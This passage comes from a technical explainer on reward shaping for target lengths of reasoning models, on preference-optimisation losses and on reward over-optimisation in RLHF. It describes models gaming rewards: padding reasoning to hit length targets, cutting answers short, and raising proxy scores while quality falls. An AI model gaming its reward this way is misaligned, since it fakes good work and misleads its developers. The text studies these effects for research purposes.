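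The robot did not stay accurate beyond the speeds it had practised. At a target of 0.6 m/s, it fell 0.04 m/s short and used 774 watts, because it lengthened its stride until its legs began to collide. A multiplier that sets the penalty for missing a target cannot give the robot a gait it did not learn in training.

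## Exact and maximum lengths for a language model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, its working in words, before it gives an answer. Developers set targets for the length of this reasoning, measured in tokens, the words and parts of words that the model produces one at a time. Every token takes time and computing power, so a limit on tokens limits both. A user may ask for an exact number of tokens or for a maximum, and the two requests call for different rewards.

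### Why developers control length

Long reasoning helps with hard problems, but models also write thousands of tokens on elementary sums that need a few hundred. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 10,177 tokens an answer and got 56.9 per cent right. They then trained it with reinforcement learning under a limit of 8,192 tokens, cutting off longer answers and marking them wrong. The average length fell to 2,915 tokens, while accuracy fell only to 55.3 per cent.

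Accuracy fell more on the hardest problems. On AIME, an American competition for strong school students, it fell from 28.9 to 24.8 per cent, and to 19.2 per cent with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Over three-quarters of the original model's AIME answers were longer than 8,192 tokens, so the limit often stopped the model before it had finished.

Unlike a target length, an open-ended reward for brevity keeps encouraging the model to shorten its answers, even when this lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried a method that rewards a correct answer for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same question. At first, training accuracy fell while the total reward rose, because the model had learned to give overly short answers to easy questions.

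Some uses also have a fixed limit. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to respond within a tenth of a second. In other uses, people might accept a long wait for a better answer, so developers want a single model that can keep its reasoning to whatever length the prompt specifies.

### The reward for an exact length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to do this. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, drawing the number at random from 100 to 4,000. Let N be the number requested and n the number the model writes, and let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for an exact length is

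C − α|N − n|.

This is the symmetric absolute penalty, combined with a reward for a correct answer. Aggarwal and Welleck set α to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction subtracts 30% of the reward for a correct answer.

Suppose the model has reached its 2,000-token target with an answer that may be wrong. Another 1,000 tokens of checking increase its expected reward only if they raise its chance of being right by more than 30 percentage points. If it has instead found the right answer after 500 tokens, writing 1,500 more increases its reward by 0.45, even if they add nothing useful.

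This second incentive may fail the double-counting test. Too little reasoning does no harm in itself. It can lead to a wrong answer, but C already penalises that. The penalty for falling short is therefore justified only if the user wants the length for its own sake, or if the penalty helps the model learn.

The value of α also matters less on some questions than the formula suggests. Aggarwal and Welleck, like the other teams in this section, trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In its standard form, as described in *Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025), the model answers the same question several times, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is correct, their rewards differ only because of length. Making α ten times larger then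 multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation by ten, which leaves the normalized rewards unchanged. So on questions that the model always gets right, a small α pushes it towards the target length about as hard as a large one. The size of α matters when some answers in the group are right and others wrong.

### The reward for a maximum length

For a maximum, Aggarwal and Welleck use

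C × clip(α(N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. The table compares the two rewards for a request of 2,000 tokens. They state the value of 0.0003 only for the exact reward, so its use in the maximum reward here is an illustration.

| Tokens written | Exact, correct answer | Exact, wrong answer | Maximum, correct answer | Maximum, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
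| 1,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a pure ceiling penalty would treat all correct answers within the limit alike. This reward falls steadily from 0.95 at 500 tokens to 0.50 at 2,000, and it keeps falling at the same rate beyond the limit. It is flat only below 333 tokens and above 3,667, each 1,667 tokens from the limit, so it acts like a ceiling penalty that starts 1,667 tokens below the number in the prompt. If the limit is under 1,667 tokens, the reward has no flat section at the short end, and a correct answer scores higher the closer it gets to the shortest possible length.

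Aggarwal and Welleck intended this because they wanted the model to save tokens when it could do so without losing accuracy, and because they thought GRPO needed a gradual slope to learn from. With the 0.5, a correct answer slightly over the limit still scores higher than a wrong one.

Multiplying by C, instead of adding it, also affects how the model should divide its effort among questions. The expected reward is the chance of being right times the value in the table for a correct answer. Going from 1,000 to 1,500 tokens lowers that value from 0.80 to 0.65, so the extra reasoning raises the expected reward only if it multiplies the chance of being right by more than 1.23. That is impossible when the chance is already 90 per cent, but a 20 per cent chance only has to rise to 25 per cent. The maximum reward thus favours short answers to easy questions and longer ones to hard questions, whereas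 the exact reward adds 0.15 for the same 500 tokens on any question.

Under this scheme, wrong answers earn nothing at any length, so the reward does not encourage shorter reasoning on problems where the model fails every attempt.

### How closely L1 kept to its lengths

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 700 steps on the exact-length reward to produce L1-Exact. They then trained L1-Exact for another 120 steps to produce L1-Max, using the maximum-length reward unless the prompt specified an exact length.

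L1-Exact's average length was within about 3 per cent of the requested length on mathematics and 20 to 40 per cent off on unfamiliar tasks. The average hides many individual misses because answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. If a model is asked for 1,000 tokens and writes 500 once and 1,500 the next time, its mean error is zero. The root-mean-square error avoids this cancellation by squaring each miss before averaging.

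| Task | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error after 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

Like the pump's errors, these can be split into bias and variance. On mathematics, nearly all the error is variation between answers. On general knowledge, the two measures are almost equal, which suggests that most answers missed in the same direction. More training on the exact reward reduced the variation on mathematics, but accuracy at long lengths fell slightly. Aggarwal and Welleck think the stricter model had less freedom to continue on harder problems.

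### Accuracy at the same length

At an average of about 750 tokens on four sets of mathematics problems, L1-Exact answered 41.2 per cent correctly and L1-Max 46.2 per cent. L1-Max was ahead on all four sets, by between 2.7 and 7.7 points. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute its lead to its ability to use fewer tokens on easy problems, where L1-Exact may use more than it needs because it aims for the same length on every problem.

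That fits the incentives in the two formulas, but the comparison can't isolate their effect, because L1-Max started from L1-Exact and trained for 120 more steps. Training on the exact reward for 500 extra steps did not improve accuracy at long lengths, so additional training alone doesn't always help. However, that result is weak evidence about answers of 750 tokens.

The lead was also uneven. With 1,024 tokens requested, L1-Max scored 16.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME and L1-Exact scored 10.2 per cent, but on the 2025 exam L1-Exact scored 12.3 per cent and L1-Max 11.9 per cent. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

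### A triangular reward against a flat one

Hammoud and colleagues ran a cleaner test of shape. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a budget that started at 256 tokens and fell in stages to 87. They kept the budget schedule the same and compared two rewards for length:

- **Triangular.** The reward rises in a straight line from zero at no tokens to its highest value at the budget, then falls to zero at twice the budget.
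- **Flat.** The reward has its highest value for every length up to the budget, then falls to zero at twice the budget.

The triangular reward is symmetric around the budget, and the flat one penalises only overshoot. Neither includes correctness, so the training procedure adds a separate reward for it to the length reward.

| Problems | Triangular: tokens | Flat: tokens | Triangular: accuracy | Flat: accuracy |
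|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 89 | 70 | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| SVAMP (reworded arithmetic) | 90 | 61 | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM+ (arithmetic altered to mislead) | 110 | 98 | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| College Math | 187 | 132 | 13.4% | 13.1% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 201 | 112 | 37.4% | 30.8% |
| Average | 135 | 94 | 57.9% | 55.0% |

The triangular reward led to higher accuracy on every set, but also to longer answers. On MATH500, answers used 79 per cent more tokens and accuracy was 6.6 points higher, while on College Math they used 42 per cent more tokens and accuracy was only 0.3 points higher. The test therefore doesn't show which reward gives better accuracy at the same length, which the L1 comparison was meant to show.

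The flat reward gives no credit for stopping below the budget, yet answers under it averaged 17 tokens below the budget on GSM8K. This is probably because the model gains by aiming below the budget to leave a safety margin, as the pump gains by aiming above its target under a shortfall penalty. The triangular reward offers no such benefit, and answers under it averaged 89 tokens, close to the budget of 87. The flat reward also failed to enforce the prompt's instruction to use exactly the budgeted number of tokens.

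Adding correctness as a separate reward may have made the problem worse. Even if it is wrong, a ten-token guess earns the full flat reward but only about a ninth of the triangular one. L1-Max avoids this problem by giving wrong answers no reward.

Other choices mattered about as much as the shape. When Hammoud and colleagues raised the weight on correctness from 0.3 to 0.6 and halved the weight on length, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.4 to 87.3 per cent, and the average answer grew by about one token. With the triangular reward, lowering the budget in equal steps raised average accuracy from 57.9 to 60.0 per cent at 140 tokens. A designer should therefore check the weights and how fast the budget shrinks before blaming the flat shape for a loss of accuracy.

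### A bonus for correct answers within the limit

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that a flat reward does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Their method, LASER, adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 only to correct answers that are no longer than a target length. A longer correct answer keeps its ordinary reward, whereas the hard limit treats it as wrong.

A version called LASER-D sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions and adjusts them during training. With this version or a close variant, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 6.1 points on the 2024 AIME while using 63 per cent fewer tokens. The baseline is the model before this training, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than the bonus.

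An answer loses the bonus if it exceeds the target by a single token, so the reward has the sudden jump that Aggarwal and Welleck avoided. The jump evidently did not prevent learning. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so it can still favour the shorter ones as long as some answers fall on each side of the target.

### A steeper penalty above the budget

Wen and colleagues chose an asymmetric penalty. For a budget of B tokens, their reward for length is

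max(1 − γ((B − n)/B)², 0),

with γ equal to 1 below the budget and 16 above it. An answer 25 per cent over budget earns nothing for length, while one 25 per cent under earns 0.94. Because the formula squares the error, going 10 per cent over costs as much as stopping 40 per cent short.

With this shape, it also pays off to aim for a limited margin below the budget. If lengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of the budget, the best average length would be about 11 per cent below the budget. Length makes up only 0.15 of the total reward, compared with 0.7 for a correct answer, so a long answer can still be worthwhile if the extra reasoning is likely to make it right.

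Their system, BudgetThinker, also inserts markers into the reasoning after each eighth of the budget to show the model how much is left. On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter version finished within a 2,000-token budget 79.8 per cent of the time, and within budgets of 4,000 or more at least 95 per cent. Its accuracy rose from 81.6 per cent with a budget of 2,000 tokens to 87.4 per cent with 10,000.

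Wen and colleagues compared BudgetThinker with ThinkPrune, which trains a model under a hard limit. The ThinkPrune model often stopped reasoning well short of the budget, much like the model with the flat reward. BudgetThinker was 5.7 per cent more accurate on average on MATH500 and another set of competition problems. The markers and the preliminary training on worked examples may explain much of that difference. Wen and colleagues found that the markers helped, but they did not test the asymmetric penalty against a symmetric one.

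### Longer budgets and larger models

L1's training covered answers of up to about 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that L1-Max trained steadily at that scale, but that its rewards fluctuated and fell behind those of other methods when answers could reach 16,384 tokens. They attribute this to the wide range of target lengths, which gives the model little practice near any one length.

Two larger projects drew their targets from a short list instead. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on computers contributed by volunteers around the world. They used the exact reward with the same α of 0.0003. One run had four targets, from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the main run had five, from 2,000 to 10,000.

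The model improved at mathematics and programming but did not learn to keep strictly to its budget. The length penalty fell much more slowly than in the team's earlier trials with smaller models, and was still falling when training ended. Jaghouar and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that a larger α might have helped. Too little training is at least as plausible an explanation, because a 4,000-token answer to a 10,000-token request already loses 1.8 points, almost twice the reward for a correct answer. They published benchmark scores only for the 10,000-token target, not for shorter ones.

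The effect of a fixed penalty per token also depends on the target length. At 0.0003 per token, a 10 per cent miss lowers the reward by 0.03 on a 1,000-token request and by 0.3 on a 10,000-token one. The reward for staying under a maximum length is affected even more. With the same coefficient and a limit of 16,384 tokens, every correct answer of up to about 14,700 tokens earns the full reward, so the model has almost no incentive to be brief. Hammoud and colleagues and Wen and colleagues avoid this by measuring each miss as a share of the budget. A developer who wants one model to handle both short and long budgets has good reason to do the same.

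In *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, NAVER Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Team (2025) trained a Korean and English model with both L1 rewards, using budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. The team trained for about 300 steps on the exact reward to teach the model to control the length of its reasoning, then for about 100 steps on the maximum reward to shorten the reasoning where possible. The main text doesn't report how closely the model kept to its budgets, so the paper is evidence only that a second team chose this order of training.

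### Padding to reach the target

An exact target can lead a model to pad its reasoning with tokens that don't improve the answer. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that their exact reward pushes the model towards the requested length even when fewer tokens would be enough. They say L1-Exact may use extra tokens on simple problems, but they did not measure how many.

To prevent padding, Wen and colleagues set the budget for each of BudgetThinker's worked examples by rounding the example's length up to the next multiple of 50. A 430-token example therefore had a budget of 450 tokens. This taught the model to stop when its answer was complete. The later reinforcement learning worked against this, because its length reward is highest when the model uses the whole budget.

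Several findings bear on padding without settling whether it happens:

- **Accuracy.** L1's accuracy on mathematics rose steadily as its reasoning grew longer, so at least some of the extra tokens were useful. The gain was less consistent on general knowledge questions, where long reasoning has less to contribute.
- **Wording.** Words of checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in L1's 4,096-token answers as in its 512-token answers. That could be careful checking or needless repetition, and a word count can't tell them apart.
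- **Missed targets.** L1's largest errors in length came when users asked for long answers to general knowledge questions. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning is of little use there. If the answers were too short, the model was declining to pad despite the penalty.

One of the paper's examples shows how extra length can help. Asked to solve a problem in 512 tokens, L1-Exact added 104,976 and 186,624 and got 391,600, which is 100,000 too much, so its final answer was wrong. With 3,600 tokens, it did the sum correctly and got the right answer. It then went through the solution again from the start, which may have been unnecessary. A single example can't show how common such errors or repetition are.

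The comparison of triangular and flat rewards is similarly ambiguous. The 19 extra tokens on GSM8K came with a 1.6-point gain in accuracy, so they were probably not all padding. But the 55 extra tokens on College Math came with almost no improvement. Hammoud and colleagues did not examine what the extra tokens contained.

Researchers could test for padding directly by stopping the model at several points in its reasoning and asking for an answer each time. If the answer is already right and stays the same to the end, the remaining tokens did not improve it, although some may have been reasonable checks. Comparing the number of these tokens under exact and maximum targets would show how many the exact target caused. Aggarwal and Welleck, Hammoud and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues did not run this test, so their results establish an incentive to pad but not how often it leads models to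 pad.

Until a developer has measured how much a model pads its reasoning, the maximum-length reward is the safer choice for controlling cost, provided that wrong answers can't earn a reward for being short. Training on exact lengths first may still help the model learn to control its length, but ending with the maximum-length reward removes the incentive to use up the rest of the budget.

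## Stopping at a target in training on human preferences

Developers also train language models on people's judgments of whole answers. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones they chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score higher. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the compared pairs.

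Neither approach starts with a target. A higher score is supposed to mean a better answer, so the natural objective is to raise the score without limit. The reason for setting a target here is that a score can be too high to be a reliable measure of quality.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this problem using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, which avoided paying for human judgements throughout. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, then optimised the proxy's score while recording the gold score. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training almost always raises the proxy score, but the gold score improves only for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.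 Larger proxy models and more training data reduce but do not remove it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, list long-winded answers and invented facts as typical symptoms.

The usual protection against over-optimisation in RLHF is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before this training. Like the pump's penalty per litre, it grows as the model moves further in pursuit of a higher score. The developer still has to find the right weight for the penalty, since a low weight allows over-optimisation and a high one prevents useful learning.

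### Three losses on one margin

The direct methods also compare the model with a reference. For each pair of answers, let π be the probability that the model gives an answer and π_ref the probability that the reference model gives it. The margin is

m = ln[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

The margin starts at zero and grows as training shifts the model towards the preferred answer. A margin of 12 means that the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one are about 160,000 times what they were before training. If both answers are 200 tokens long, training can reach this margin by raising the probability of each token in the preferred answer by only 3 per cent and lowering the probability of each token in the rejected answer by 3 per cent.

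Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show that three well-known methods differ mainly in the loss they apply to this margin:

- **Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)** uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−βm)).
- **Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC)** uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βm).
- **Identity Preference Optimization (IPO)** uses a squared loss, τ(m − 1/(2τ))².

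The positive coefficients β and τ control how far the model may move from the reference. If both are 0.1, the hinge reaches zero at a margin of 10, and IPO's target is a margin of 5.

Training moves the margin in the direction that lowers the loss, with a push equal in size to the loss's slope. At a margin of 12, the three pushes are:

- DPO's push is 0.1/(1 + exp(1.2)) = 0.023, upwards.
- SLiC's hinge is max(0, 1 − 1.2) = 0. The curve is flat there, so there is no push.
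- IPO's push is 2 × 0.1 × (12 − 5) = 1.4, downwards.

| Margin | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 up | 0.1 up | 1.0 up |
| 5 | 0.038 up | 0.1 up | 0 |
| 8 | 0.031 up | 0.1 up | 0.6 down |
| 12 | 0.023 up | 0 | 1.4 down |
| 20 | 0.012 up | 0 | 3.0 down |

For a single pair, DPO's loss is open-ended because it keeps falling as the margin m grows, though more and more slowly. SLiC's hinge loss is a shortfall penalty, 0.1 × max(0, 10 − m), which is zero once the margin reaches 10. IPO's loss is a symmetric squared penalty around a margin of 5.

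The directions in the table matter more than the sizes, because papers scale IPO's loss differently. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) gives the loss without the τ in front, which makes the push at 12 ten times as large. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it as (βm − ½)², which makes the push 0.14. All three versions have the same target, and a developer can offset the difference in scale by changing the learning rate. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βm − 1)², so a coefficient of 0.1 puts the target at 10 instead of 5. A developer who takes the coefficient from one paper and the formula from another can therefore double the target by accident.

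A pair's margin can still change when the pair itself contributes no gradient, because training on other pairs updates the same network. These updates may move the margin well past the hinge's threshold. The original method in *SLiC-HF* (2023) adds a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has no such term in its loss and instead measures the margin against a reference model, as here.

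### Pairs on which everyone agrees

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue for IPO's penalty for exceeding the target by considering pairs on which raters agree almost completely.

Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and the training data contain judgements of both kinds in that proportion. The people who chose B then push the margin in B's favour. Under DPO, the two pushes balance when

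βm = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Under IPO, they balance at m = (2p − 1)/(2τ). With both coefficients set to 0.1, the best margins in favour of A are as follows.

| Share preferring A | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 10 or more | 5 |

So DPO does have a stopping point when raters disagree, because the minority's choices penalize too large a margin, which the loss otherwise would not do. As the minority shrinks toward zero, the margin at which training stops grows without limit. Raising agreement from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much to that margin as raising it from 50 to 91 per cent, although the first change barely affects how many raters prefer the answer.

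When everyone prefers answer A to answer B, DPO's best policy never gives B, whatever the value of β, the coefficient that should keep the model near the reference. In IPO, the coefficient τ still limits how far the best policy moves from the reference. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and everyone prefers A, IPO's best policy gives A 62 per cent of the time with τ at 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time with τ at 0.1.

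Full agreement in the data is common even when people disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B and three people chosen at random rate the pair, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three choose A. If only one person rates it, the recorded preference is always unanimous.

Azar and colleagues tested this on small problems with no language model. One problem had three possible answers, and the data contained a single comparison of each pair, all consistent with one ranking. The policy trained with DPO ended up choosing the top answer every time at every τ they tried, while the one trained with IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. DPO also gave zero probability to an answer that had never won a comparison. Azar and colleagues expect that to be the more common problem in practice, because many answers appear only once in a small dataset and may never win.

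These tests show that the flaw is real, but it can develop more freely in them than in a language model. Each answer had its own adjustable number, and training ran for 18,000 steps on two or three comparisons. A language model uses the same parameters for many prompts, so disagreement about similar pairs may limit the margin on a pair that only one person rated. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that developers can also stop training early. They think ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward model never reaches the infinite scores needed to fit unanimous data exactly.

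### Comparing the losses on summaries

Tang and colleagues compared six losses on a language model that summarises text. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. They varied β and the learning rate and evaluated each model every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000. Quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, even though there was no separate reward model to over-optimise. All six losses reached a similar peak at a similar KL divergence.

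Comparing IPO's squared loss with a truncated version, [max(0, 1 − βm)]², most directly tests the effect of penalizing a margin m above the target. The two losses are identical up to the target, but the truncated one is flat beyond it. Both performed best with β near 1, while most of the other losses needed a value near 10. When β was large, both also kept the model closer to its starting point than the other losses did. Pushing the margin back down therefore made little visible difference in this test, and the shape the two losses share below the target probably explains most of the similarity in their results.

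The two-sided loss did no clear harm either. The exponential loss, which never stops pushing the margin up, peaked slightly higher than the rest, but Tang and colleagues warn that the difference may not be statistically significant. When another language model, PaLM 2, judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

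Those results support tuning β before changing the loss. They are weaker evidence for a developer who cannot try several values, because comparing the losses at their best settings does not show how badly each does at a poor one. They also come from a single task. IPO was designed for unanimous preferences, which Tang and colleagues note almost never occur in practice.

### Target margins that do not stop training

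Some newer methods have a "target margin" that is not a target in the sense of a stopping point. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives their common form, in which the developer subtracts a constant γ₀ inside the logistic loss. With DPO's scaled margin βm, this becomes

ln(1 + exp(−(βm − γ₀))).

With γ₀ at 1 and β at 0.1, the upward push on a margin of 12 is 0.045, about twice what it is in DPO without γ₀. The constant shifts the curve to the right, so training pushes harder for longer, and the push never falls to zero.

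Other work varies the constant from pair to pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets a larger margin for stronger preferences, using data on which of two preferences is stronger. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets a larger margin when the reference model gives both answers a low probability. Either method may spread training effort more sensibly over the pairs, but a larger constant does not prevent training from pushing a margin too far.

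*ξ-DPO* (2026) returns to IPO's approach of stopping at a target. It minimises the distance between a chosen value and the gap between the two answers' rewards, instead of making a large gap ever more likely. It measures the gap as a ratio bounded between −1 and 1, so the developer can choose the target by looking at the gaps before training, without tuning β at the same time.

A target for the gap between the two answers' log ratios does not determine the probability of either answer. IPO's target of 5 is met if the preferred answer's log ratio is +2.5 and the rejected answer's is −2.5. It is also met if they are −5 and −10, in which case the model has become less likely to write either answer. Calibrated DPO, one of the methods compared in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, adds a squared penalty for each answer. With a coefficient of 0.1, these penalties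 pull the preferred answer's log ratio towards +5 and the rejected answer's towards −5. A developer who cares about the preferred answer's probability as well as its lead over the rejected one needs a term of this kind.

### Finding where a learned score stops helping

In RLHF, the developer can set the target on the reward model's score. Moskovitz and colleagues set targets on two rewards at once when they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the original line. The other measured whether the model's line had the same intent as the original, such as asking a question or giving information. Human ratings were too expensive, so they judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of the text.

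To find the targets, they first trained the model on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty, and plotted quality against the reward. As the reward increased, quality rose to a peak and then fell. They call the reward at the peak the proxy point.

Because the two rewards are correlated, the best value of one may depend on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the quality scores across both rewards and took its highest point. The resulting pair of targets differed from the peaks found for each reward separately, and training towards this pair led to better results.

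They then compared several ways of using the proxy points, all built on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The constrained versions adjust the weight on each reward during training, using multipliers like those in the walking-robot experiments.

| Method | Main aim | Rule for each reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Raise a fixed mix of the rewards | None, apart from the KL penalty | Below the two best |
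| PPO-SAT | Hit the proxy points | Squared penalty with a fixed weight | Below the two best |
| All-PPO | Raise a fixed mix of the rewards | At most the proxy point | Below the two best |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | At least the proxy point | Second best |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Exactly the proxy point | Slightly the best at the end |

μ-PPO's intent reward kept rising past its proxy point, probably because training on the other reward raised it and an "at least" rule cannot push it back down. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this overshoot may explain why μ-PPO finished slightly behind. "At least" might have been expected to work as well as "exactly", as it often does for walking robots, because staying close to the original model normally pulls the rewards down.

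PPO-SAT, which uses a two-sided penalty, did worse than μ-PPO, which uses a one-sided rule. The penalty's shape may not be the only reason, since PPO-SAT's weights were fixed while μ-PPO's could change. PPO-SAT's squared penalty also increases with variation in the rewards, whereas μ-PPO's rule concerns only their average. All-PPO kept both rewards below their proxy points, as intended, but its training was less stable, which Moskovitz and colleagues believe hurt its performance.

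Quality also depended on the position of the target, and was lower when ξ-PPO's targets were moved 10 per cent in either direction. With lower targets, quality rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With higher targets, the aim of staying close to the original model had little influence on training, and the rewards were pushed past the point where they were useful.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers used ten runs to choose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. When they trained for three times as long, ordinary PPO was less stable than ξ-PPO because its weights suited only the original training length.

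They also tried to avoid the preliminary runs by checking quality during a single run and moving the targets towards better results. This saved much computation and performed well, although some searches settled on a local optimum. The range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started close to good ones.

Every version needs some access to the real measure of quality to locate the peak. The evidence is also narrow because it comes from a small model, two rewards and, for most comparisons, five runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the "exactly" version as a baseline for a single reward model, itself a language model, and found the proxy point by comparing the reward with a gold model's score.

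### Rewards with a ceiling

A simpler approach is to cap the reward used in training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tried the capped reward min(r, 5), where r is the reward model's score, on a language model with 2 billion parameters. Lower caps reduced over-optimisation. Raising the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the reward model's score but improving the answers.

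Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the sharp ceiling with a smooth one:

1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. A lead of 2 points earns 0.88, a lead of 4 earns 0.98 and a lead of 8 earns 0.9997. The reward rises fastest near the start of training, when most answers score about the same as the reference, and almost levels off later. Like a cap, it gives the model no reason to lower a score that is already too high.

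PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. Azar and colleagues similarly derived IPO by maximising the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1, instead of the unbounded log odds. With a KL penalty of weight τ, any reward between 0 and 1 limits the best margin between two answers to 1/τ. A ceiling on the reward can therefore produce a finite best margin even though the reward itself never penalises excess. But Fu and colleagues normally used a KL weight of 0.005, which puts the limit at 200, too high to offer much protection.

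The table shows how often another language model, acting as a judge, preferred the model's answers after this training to its answers before. The figures are adjusted for length because judges tend to favour long answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0% | 3.4 times |
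| Log-sigmoid, with a ceiling but no floor | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

The clipped reward failed completely even though it has a ceiling at any given moment. This is probably because the ceiling follows the running average, so it rises as scores rise and doesn't provide a fixed stopping point.

The gap between PAR and the unchanged score exaggerates PAR's benefit to a careful developer. It was measured after one full pass through the training data, when the model trained on unchanged scores had already collapsed, and a careful developer would have stopped earlier. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The training reward also levels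 off during this period, which developers can use as a signal to stop without repeated outside evaluations.

On a different dataset, training on unchanged scores collapsed for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while training with PAR remained stable. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, improved steadily with either reward.

Some of the benefit may come from more stable training rather than from preventing the model from exploiting errors in the score. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make that harder. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, so developers using GRPO have less reason to expect a large improvement from bounding the reward. A ceiling may still help if the reward model is unreliable at high scores.

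Two of the authors checked the automatic judge on 200 pairs of answers from the runs with PAR. One preferred the trained model's answer 70 per cent of the time and the other 71.5 per cent, close to the judge's 68.5 per cent. Each agreed with the judge on about three-quarters of the pairs, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

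## Penalising gains as well as losses in measures of side effects

The pump's fill, a robot's speed and a reward model's score are all quantities the designer chose to control. An agent can hit its target exactly and still do damage, because its reward leaves out almost everything else in its environment. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase that stands in the shortest path. No designer can list every such accident and set a penalty for each.

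A side-effect penalty covers them together. It compares the world after the agent's action with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The agent then maximises

r − βd,

where r is the task reward, d is the size of the difference and β is a weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two cases that the weight has to separate. Walking round the vase takes only slightly longer than walking through it, so a modest penalty makes the agent go round. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should exceed the penalty for the eggs.

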